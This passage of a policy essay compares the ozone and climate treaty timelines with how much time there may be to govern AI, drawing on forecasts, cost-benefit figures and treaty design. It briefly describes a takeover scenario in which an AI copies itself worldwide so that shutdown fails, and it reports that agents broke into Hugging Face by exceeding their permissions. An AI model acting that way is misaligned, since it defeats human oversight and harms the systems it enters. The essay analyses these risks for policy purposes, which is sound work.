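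For ozone, *A* was 13 years, from Molina and Rowland's paper in 1974 to the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Rich countries then took nine years to end CFC production, and the level of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked about four years later, around 2000, so the whole response took about 26 years.

The amount of CFCs in the air can keep rising after emissions start to fall because CFCs last so long. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, survives for about 100 years on average, so only around 1% of it breaks down each year. If the amount in the air is growing by 3% a year, yearly emissions must equal 4% of that amount, because they also replace the 1% that breaks down. If producers halve their emissions to 2%, they still add twice as much as breaks down. They would have to cut emissions by three-quarters to stop the growth, so the 50% cut agreed in 1987 was too small. For CFC-11,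 which lasts about 50 years, the same calculation gives a cut of 60%.

To estimate *W*, we need to know what would have happened without a treaty. Newman and colleagues simulated this in *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons Had Not Been Regulated?* (2009). They assumed production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3% a year. In their model, the world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. In the 2050s, the air over the tropics becomes cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole, and nearly all the ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere disappears within about five years. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin more than doubles in summer at northern mid-latitudes.

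| Harm | Date without a treaty | Warning time | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic ozone hole | About 1982 | 8 years | −18 years |
| Loss of 17% of the world's ozone | 2020 | 46 years | 20 years |
| Collapse over the tropics | About 2053 | 79 years | 53 years |

The same response therefore came 18 years too late for one harm and decades early for the others. The later dates are less certain, since people would probably have cut CFC use long before sunburn became that common. The delegates in Montreal also couldn't have known they had 20 years to spare, because forecasts of global ozone loss had been shrinking.

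### Why climate change has no single deadline

The same subtraction works badly for climate change, because the harm increases with each fraction of a degree. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, campaigners led people to see the 1.5°C target as a cliff edge, although the science pointed to many thresholds at different temperatures. For example, the IPCC expects 1.5°C of warming to destroy 70 to 90% of the world's coral reefs, while large ice sheets would melt over centuries or millennia. It may already be too late to save most reefs, but there may still be time to protect other things.

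For climate change, it makes more sense to calculate how much warming a delay adds. The planet has warmed by about 1.4°C and is warming by roughly 0.02°C a year. If net carbon dioxide emissions fell in a straight line from today's level to zero over 40 years, the average rate of warming in that period would be half the present one, which would add 0.4°C, for a peak of about 1.8°C. If countries waited ten years and then made the same cuts, the peak would be about 2.0°C. The extra 0.2°C would build up gradually over the ten years and last for centuries.

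Once net emissions reach zero, the temperature should stop rising within years rather than decades, which is sooner than the Charney group's warning about slow ocean warming suggests. The oceans would keep absorbing carbon dioxide, and the drop in the amount left in the air would roughly cancel the warming still to come. The temperature would hardly fall, however, and the sea would keep rising for centuries. Most of the remaining delay in stopping warming comes from the time it takes to replace power stations, vehicles and factories.

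### Thirteen years at the pace of AI

In the 13 years between the CFC warning and the Montreal Protocol, the amount of the main CFCs in the air roughly doubled. AI capabilities are growing much faster. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) put the doubling time of METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, at 4 to 4.5 months. At one doubling every four months, it would double 39 times in 13 years.

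Thirty-nine doublings would multiply a 16-hour horizon by about 550 billion, to more than four billion years of full-time work. That can't be a sensible forecast, because METR measures a task by how long people take to do it, and nobody can do a task that long. But the calculation does show that negotiators who took 13 years would end up regulating a technology completely different from the one that first worried them.

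A 550-billion-fold increase in METR's time horizon would not show that AI had become 550 billion times as dangerous. Danger also depends on what goals a system has, what it can connect to and whether anyone can stop it, and the horizon measures none of these. Doublings also differ in how much they matter. The one from one minute to two made nobody less safe, but one that allowed AI to do research without people could matter more than all the earlier ones put together.

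It is unclear what horizon on this scale, if any, would let an AI company do without human programmers, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In April, Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one because a new Claude model had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI would reach the lower figure more than six months sooner.

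### Fast and slow forecasts

The shortest forecasts now come from the AI Futures Project. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. The term means AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

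METR's findings at Anthropic were the main reason. Cotra explains why a doubling of overall AI progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. AI improves through better methods and more computing power. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it without more computing power takes nine times the labour. Easy discoveries also run out faster, so Cotra guesses that AI is now making researchers about ten times as productive. If better AI raises that number, progress could keep accelerating, and she calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

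Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, about 12 times, in informal polls. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought. OpenAI's results are also a reason for caution, because its agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor the training of a model but in only 25% of attempts to write certain kinds of code for running models. If even a few steps still need people, those steps limit how much AI can speed up the whole process.

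The AI Futures Project supports its forecast with several methods, most of which give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods draw on the same information about Anthropic. The group's forecasts have also been unstable. In August its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one the group now infers from METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes Lifland as saying that his median date for the superhuman researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. A median that moved three years in three months is likely to move again, in either direction.

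Slower forecasts put AGI decades later. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

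Part of this gap comes from the definitions. The institute's AGI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while the AI Futures Project's superhuman researcher only has to do AI research. The survey also came before METR's report. The slow forecasters also have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. That is a good reason to distrust the slow forecasts for the next year or two, but a weaker reason to distrust them about 2050, because someone can misjudge the pace of progress on tests and still be right that the last obstacles will take decades.

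Warning time ends at the point of no return, which could come well before or after any of these milestones. In the essay, thezvi distinguishes between when AI reaches a given capability, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and when a takeover becomes visible. He considers a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not, and passing the point of no return that year unlikely but realistic. Lifland fears that people could lose control of their future within 3 to 12 months, and by the same account, Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

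### Can people undo the damage?

CFCs and carbon dioxide keep doing harm long after people stop emitting them. AI is easier to deal with in this respect, because a computer stops as soon as someone cuts the power. If people stopped a dangerous system in time, the last term in the formula, *L*, would be close to zero.

But switching off computers doesn't remove the AI. A trained model is a file, and unlike a CFC molecule, it doesn't decay. If someone has stolen or published it, people can run it again on other machines. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the instructions for training a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model too. In the decisive scenario, the system copies itself around the world so that cutting the power in one place achieves little.

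In the accumulative scenario, people could still switch off the computers, but society would no longer function without them. Suppose a profession's members are spread evenly across 40-year careers, and young people stop joining because they expect AI to take over. The profession would lose a quarter of its members in ten years and half in 20. Human expertise would disappear at a rate similar to that at which CFC-11 disappears from the atmosphere. Replacing it would take many years and require teachers from the same shrinking profession.

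People can rebuild lost skills, but slowly and at great expense. American companies started almost no new nuclear reactors for about three decades. The two they then built at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were finished about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because the industry had lost the necessary experience. The United States could still draw on universities, other industries and foreign suppliers. A society that had automated most professions at once would have fewer sources of expertise.

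Dependence on AI systems would be reversible in principle for a long time, but reversing it would require greater sacrifices each year. As with climate change, there might be no single moment when reversal became impossible. At some point voters would refuse to make those sacrifices, and keeping the AI systems might look quite reasonable.

### How much time there might be for AI

These pieces allow a rough calculation for three AI scenarios. The first row of the table assumes a decisive catastrophe with a point of no return one year after METR's report of November 2026. The second row puts the same catastrophe in 2050 and counts the years from 2026. The third assumes that the prosperous democracy described earlier passes its point of no return after 20 years, and that rebuilding human staff takes ten. The table assumes that stopping a few companies from training AI takes almost no time once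 everyone has agreed. For the time needed to reach agreement, it uses both the 13 years from the CFC warning to the treaty and the 28 months from the announcement of the ozone hole to the treaty.

| AI scenario | Warning time | Time to carry out | To spare if agreement takes 13 years | To spare if agreement takes 28 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive, 2027 | 1 year | Near zero | −12 years | −1.3 years |
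| Decisive, 2050 | 24 years | Near zero | 11 years | 22 years |
| Accumulative | 20 years | 10 years | −3 years | 8 years |

Whether there would be time to prevent a decisive catastrophe depends heavily on the forecast. If the point of no return comes in 2050, even the slower negotiations would finish 11 years before it. If it comes in 2027, only a response far faster than any ozone treaty would be in time, such as a decision by the companies themselves. Twenty-eight months is also a low estimate of how long negotiations would take, because by 1985 diplomats already had a convention and years of preparation.

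The accumulative scenario gives nearly as much warning as the decisive one in 2050, but leaves much less time to spare, because people would have to replace what they had come to depend on. The 20 years of warning are counted from the first automated insurance office. If nobody found the evidence convincing until the tenth year, people would be 13 years short of the time they needed with slow negotiations, and about 2 years short with fast ones.

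Counting the warning from METR's report may seem unfair to the people who raised the alarm earlier, since the warning for ozone is counted from a theory. If Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) counts as the equivalent for AI, a point of no return in 2027 would mean 13 years of warning, the same as the time between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal Protocol. Critics can answer that Bostrom had no tested theory like Molina and Rowland's. But accepting the earlier date would not give anyone more time now, because 12 of the 13 years had passed by 2026.

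## Whether warnings lead to action

The time people would have to deal with AI depends heavily on how long they take to agree. Scientists gave governments clear warnings of both ozone depletion and climate change in the 1970s, but the two cases suggest very different answers about how long agreement takes. Governments had a treaty on CFCs within 13 years and went on to end production. They have had climate treaties since 1992, yet carbon dioxide emissions reached another record in 2026. The difference is due in large part to money, and not to the quality of the forecasts.

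### What each treaty was worth to the United States

The United States pushed hardest for the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, and then refused to join the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2007) attributes both decisions to American officials' and senators' belief that Montreal would give Americans far more than it cost them and that Kyoto would do the reverse. He uses estimates the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made at the time for ozone, and figures from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for climate, which were influential while the United States was deciding. The amounts are in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

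| Choice for the United States | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The same CFC cuts, made alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| The same carbon cuts, made alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

Each dollar spent on the Montreal Protocol would bring Americans about $170 in benefits, and each dollar spent on the Kyoto Protocol about four cents. Montreal's benefits were large because the EPA expected more than five million Americans to die of skin cancer by 2165 if CFC use continued unchecked, and only 200,000 if production fell by half. Kyoto's were small because the treaty required only modest cuts, and none from developing countries. Nordhaus and Boyer calculated that Kyoto would reduce warming by 0.03°C by 2100.

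All these estimates are rough, but the contrast would hold even if they were far off. If the EPA had overstated the benefits of the Montreal Protocol tenfold, the true benefits would still have been 17 times the costs. The benefits of the Kyoto Protocol would have had to be 27 times larger to equal its costs.

Americans would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had, as the second row of the table shows. For the United States, then, ozone depletion was not a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each country does best by leaving the work to others, so that all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. People often describe both ozone depletion and climate change that way. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), for example, warns of free riding in both cases.

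They still needed a treaty, because acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage. Projections at the time put ozone loss in 2050 at 15.7% without controls, 10.4% if only the United States acted and 1.9% under the treaty. For 2100, the projections were 50%, 49% and 1.2%.

European governments also seem to have followed their interests. Britain resisted limits on CFCs, which the British company Imperial Chemical Industries exported in large quantities. It was later among the keenest supporters of Kyoto, where it accepted a cut of 8% from 1990 levels when its emissions had already fallen by 5%. Germany accepted the same target when its emissions were already down by 10%, after East German industry collapsed. Russia promised not to exceed its 1990 emissions, but by 1997 it was emitting only 70% as much, so its promise required no cuts.

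A guest post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog (2012) accuses Sunstein of rewriting the history of ozone policy to credit a cost-benefit analysis that did not drive it. The order of events partly supports this criticism. The United States banned most CFC aerosols nine years before White House economists compared the costs and benefits of a treaty. By Sunstein's account, the Senate had also voted 80 to 2 for deep cuts before that comparison settled the argument inside the Reagan administration. But Sunstein doesn't claim that senators studied the figures. He thinks a rough sense of the stakes was enough, partly because people could easily picture skin cancer and give up spray cans.

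Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objects that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. This difference helps explain why Kyoto looked so expensive, so the objection adds to Sunstein's account more than it contradicts it.

### Why DuPont changed sides

The Montreal Protocol cost little because replacements for CFCs were expected soon, and those replacements depended on a few companies. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont went from opposing regulation to supporting it largely because of its profits.

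The loss of the aerosol market left American producers with too many factories, and for more than a decade CFC prices rose no faster than inflation. DuPont's scientists had identified several possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but these were too toxic or too expensive. No customer would pay more while CFCs were available, so the company stopped funding the research in the early 1980s.

A worldwide limit on CFCs would create the market that substitutes lacked. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, with higher profit margins because few competitors could make them. Customers would hardly notice, since the refrigerant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont's resulting alliance with environmental groups as one of "the green and the greedy".

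In June 1986 two DuPont scientists tested what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September, DuPont publicly called for a worldwide limit on emissions. The company explained that it had opposed further rules because the theory predicted only gradual damage, which it thought left time to finish the research first. It still saw no immediate danger, but it now expected the main uncertainties to last for decades and concluded that limiting emissions in the meantime would be prudent.

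DuPont therefore used the slowness of the harm as a reason to wait and underestimated how long it would take to become certain. It published this statement more than a year after scientists announced the ozone hole.

DuPont's support had limits, as it wanted 20 to 30 years to replace CFCs while the EPA wanted ten. Smith (1998) describes the company as lobbying for a binding treaty from 1986 to 1988, but *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, says it campaigned against effective controls even after Montreal. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone was also declining outside Antarctica, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. An environmental lawyer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* said the company's change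 of position was late but better than none.

Oil companies had much less reason to convert than DuPont did. CFCs were one barely profitable product among many for DuPont, whereas an oil company sells little besides fuel. An oil company also couldn't expect to dominate the market for solar panels the way DuPont hoped to dominate the one for new refrigerants.

### How the treaty kept countries in

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) gives more credit to the design of the Montreal Protocol. He argues that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require large changes all at once, and that improving one of these often weakens another. When the United States abandoned Kyoto, for example, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for the carbon their forests absorbed before they would ratify it. The treaty kept them as members but achieved less.

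The Kyoto Protocol's main penalty shows how hard compliance is to enforce. A country that exceeded its emissions limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country also had to consent to its next limit, so an offender could insist on a looser one or refuse to sign.

Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed not to trade with non-members in CFCs or products containing them. They never had to carry out the threat. Barrett thinks it was credible because a ban would have helped the countries imposing it, by preventing production from moving to non-members. A similar ban would be much harder to apply to carbon, because making almost anything releases some carbon, and making two identical products can release very different amounts.

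Poorer countries also had a financial incentive to join. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced more than 90% of its CFCs. From 1990 a fund paid developing countries' extra costs of complying, and rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to it by July 2007. In return, developing countries accepted the same final limits as everyone else, though with more time to meet them.

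It is hard to say how much of the success came from this design, because the problem was also easier. Barrett himself calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable". Falkner (2005) considers the 1987 agreement only a partial solution and credits later developments with making it effective. That fits Barrett's view that a good treaty is one its members can strengthen. Barrett also cites an estimate that Montreal had already cut greenhouse gases by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to, because CFCs also warm the planet. He concludes that separate agreements on particular gases and industries would work better than one treaty covering everything.

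Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that Barrett later criticised the Paris Agreement on similar grounds.

### Five conditions for a warning shot to work

A post on The Option Space, a newsletter about AI and international politics, asks when a warning shot leads to an international agreement. It compares the ozone hole with two nuclear accidents and the Covid pandemic, and finds that agreement is more likely under five conditions:

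- An existing institution has the expertise and standing to bring governments together.
- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' interests point in the same direction.
- Solutions are ready to use.

The post draws on a model by the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how health and transport policy was made in Washington. Kingdon described three "streams" that usually flow separately. In the first, people come to recognise a problem. In the second, specialists develop solutions, often long before anyone asks for them. The third is politics, including elections and the public mood. When the three meet, a "policy window" opens briefly, and people who have been waiting with a proposal can push it through.

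Chernobyl is the clearest example. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had nuclear experts, lawyers who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union as a member. Within five months of the explosion, governments adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping affected countries deal with it.

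The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 frightened many people, and about 140,000 left their homes, but it harmed nobody abroad and led to no treaty. The American nuclear industry responded by setting up an institute to inspect its plants and compare their performance, and operators around the world copied the institute after Chernobyl.

The table applies the five conditions to the four cases, using the newsletter's accounts but correcting two points about ozone.

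| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | Covid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Only after the treaty | Disputed |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aligned interests | No | Yes | Mostly | Weakly |
| Ready solutions | Domestic only | Yes | Expected in about five years | Partly |
| Result | No treaty | Two treaties in 5 months | Treaty in 28 months | Treaty after over 3 years of talks, without the US |

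Delegates signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole, so knowing the cause can't be essential to action. The substitutes weren't ready either. The newsletter says DuPont had already developed profitable ones, but in its statement the company asked for about five years and better incentives. Apparently it was enough that DuPont, the main producer, expected to have a solution and profit from it.

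Chernobyl met all five conditions, but in the two conventions that followed, governments promised only to warn and help one another, which requires almost nothing of them until there is an accident. They didn't adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994. The five-month response is therefore weak evidence of how long governments would take to agree to restrict a valuable technology.

Four cases are also far too few to test the model. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and these cases cover at most four of them. The newsletter's author derived the conditions from the same cases, so the good fit isn't independent evidence for the model. The author calls the result a rough map rather than a predictive model, and Sunstein similarly warns about drawing lessons from two treaties.

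### How AI compares

AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. The nearest substitute is the series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits the summits with producing the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI and commitments from leading companies. But the commitments are voluntary, and each summit depends heavily on the country hosting it. The paper recommends a small permanent staff, though the summits would still have no inspectors. It also recommends keeping the focus on the most advanced systems, partly because a clear, narrow scope helped the Montreal Protocol.

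Some harms from AI would have a clearer cause than others. When an AI agent breaks into a computer network, investigators can often trace the attack, but they may still disagree about whether to blame the model, the company that deployed it or someone who misused it. Much of the evidence would be in the company's records. The gradual harms in the accumulative scenario would be harder to attribute. If people trusted their government less after ten years of using AI, an AI company could blame the economy, the press or the government itself.

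Harm could easily cross borders, because companies sell the same AI systems in many countries and a system that copied itself could spread to any of them. The accumulative scenario might look more like Three Mile Island, because each country would automate its own offices and army. Voters would probably treat the consequences as a domestic matter, even if competition with other countries drove the automation.

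The interests at stake in AI resemble those in both atmospheric cases. A few companies lead the field, as with CFCs, which makes negotiation easier. But governments expect AI to bring economic growth and military strength, so restricting it looks more like restricting fossil fuels. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists competition and coordination failures among the pressures that worsen every kind of AI risk.

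Sunstein's method helps show where the disagreement lies. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so preventing the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be worth $3.4 quadrillion. A treaty that lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would therefore be worth $3.4 trillion to Americans. If the treaty also reduced American output by 1%, it would cost about $300 billion a year, and the total cost would equal that benefit in about eleven years.

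If the treaty reduced risk ten times as much, it would look much more like Montreal. If it didn't reduce risk at all, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider possible, it would look worse than Kyoto. The EPA could use medical data to estimate deaths from skin cancer. Nobody has comparable data for AI, so governments with the same values could reach opposite conclusions about the same treaty.

Acting alone on AI is also less attractive than it was on CFCs. If a leading country stopped developing AI, it would immediately give up the benefits of further development, while others could catch up. It would probably gain no more time than the length of its lead. American cuts in CFCs would also have gained only limited time, but they cost so little that they were worth making anyway.

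A treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade ban by denying advanced computer chips to countries that refused to join. Very few companies can make these chips, and members would have a reason to enforce the ban if they feared that a non-member might overtake them. But the United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, under terms that have changed several times, so China might see a ban as an extension of American policy rather than a way to enforce common rules.

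AI is furthest from meeting the condition that a solution be ready. The equivalent of DuPont's substitutes for CFCs would be AI systems that were just as useful, reliably safe and more profitable to sell. Grey and Segerie cite a company ranking from summer 2025 in which no AI developer scored above a D for its plans to manage existential risks. Narrower measures, such as better computer security, outside testing and compulsory reporting of accidents, are available and would be useful, but they are closer to the conventions adopted after Chernobyl than to a phase-out of CFCs.

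### From an incident to a rule

OpenAI's response to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a small test of how quickly a company reacts. Within nine weeks at most, by the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI had designed a test for this kind of behaviour and reported that the new model passed. It could act so fast because it needed nobody's agreement, but it also wrote the test, ran it and published the result itself. The case is good evidence that a company can respond quickly to a fault it wants to fix, but much weaker evidence about faults that make a product more profitable.

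Voluntary pledges involve more companies, but they have a similar weakness. At the Seoul summit in 2024, developers from several continents promised to present plans for managing serious risks by the next summit, in Paris. A company that broke this promise would risk embarrassment rather than a fine. Anthropic also voluntarily let METR examine its research data in 2026, and the company decided how much of the evidence METR could publish.

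Enforceable rules have taken longer. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 alarmed many politicians, and the European Union added rules for general-purpose models to its AI Act. The act became law in August 2024, and these rules began to apply a year later, 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. They require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A 2025 California law also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents.

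Thirty-three months is close to the 28 months between the announcement of the ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol. Negotiators had a head start in both cases. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT made the subject urgent, and diplomats already had the Vienna Convention when the ozone hole became news. But if METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it would double about eight times in 33 months.

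OpenAI's support for a law requiring companies to publish signs of accelerating AI progress partly resembles DuPont's position in 1986. DuPont wanted as many countries as possible to join the ozone treaty because it feared that production would move to countries outside it. A leading AI company may likewise accept a rule more readily if its rivals have to obey it too. But OpenAI would only have to publish information, whereas DuPont eventually stopped making CFCs. Support for disclosure is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would accept limits on what they build.

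### Would an IPCC for AI help?

Two expert bodies now review AI for governments in roughly the way the IPCC reviews climate research. One, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the Bletchley summit and published the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025. Later that year the United Nations General Assembly created the other, a scientific panel of 40 experts that is to report annually. Both describe the evidence and leave policy to governments.

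A body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) can help governments agree on the facts. Government delegates approve the summaries of its reports line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the science afterwards. A detailed review of ozone science by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization in 1986 helped prepare for the Montreal Protocol negotiations.

Climate policy stalled mostly after governments had accepted the science. Expert reports could not make coal more expensive or get countries to trust each other. If AI policy stalls because countries and companies gain from continuing to develop AI, describing the danger better will not be enough to restart it.

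The IPCC's methods would also be hard to apply to AI. Each full IPCC assessment takes roughly five to seven years, and at the recent pace METR's time horizon would double 15 to 21 times in that period. With annual reports, it would double three times between editions, and Bengio's group also publishes brief updates in between. Getting access to evidence is a harder problem, because scientific panels rely mainly on published research and AI companies keep much of the most important evidence to themselves.

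Another kind of panel under the ozone treaty might be a better model. Its engineers and industry specialists advised governments on which uses of CFCs had workable substitutes and how soon companies could switch, so governments could tighten the limits without guessing what was feasible. A similar panel for AI could compare methods of testing and controlling AI systems and tell governments which were reliable enough to require by law.

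### Sudden incidents and gradual harm

Quick reactions to an incident are poor evidence of how quickly people will respond to gradual harm. They show how fast people can act once they agree that something has gone wrong. Nobody needed a long study to establish that the reactor at Chernobyl had exploded. With asbestos and carbon dioxide, much of the delay came from arguments over how serious the harm was and who should pay to stop it.

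The ozone hole sped up the response to a gradual problem, but the same chemicals were causing both the sudden loss over Antarctica and the slow loss elsewhere, so cutting CFCs reduced both. The response to an AI incident may not help with gradual risks in the same way. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI worked on stopping its agents from exceeding their permissions. That addresses behaviour that could contribute to a decisive catastrophe, but it does nothing to preserve human jobs or keep officials who can refuse an order in their posts. It may even encourage companies and governments to replace people sooner, because it makes AI agents more dependable.

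Gradual harms can prompt action without any incident. Americans gave up CFC spray cans because of a theory, and the European Commission proposed its AI Act before most people had used a chatbot. Giving up the spray cans was easy because it cost consumers little, and the first draft of the AI Act required little of the companies building the most advanced models. Automation would be harder to limit because of a forecast, since businesses would have to give up savings they were already making.
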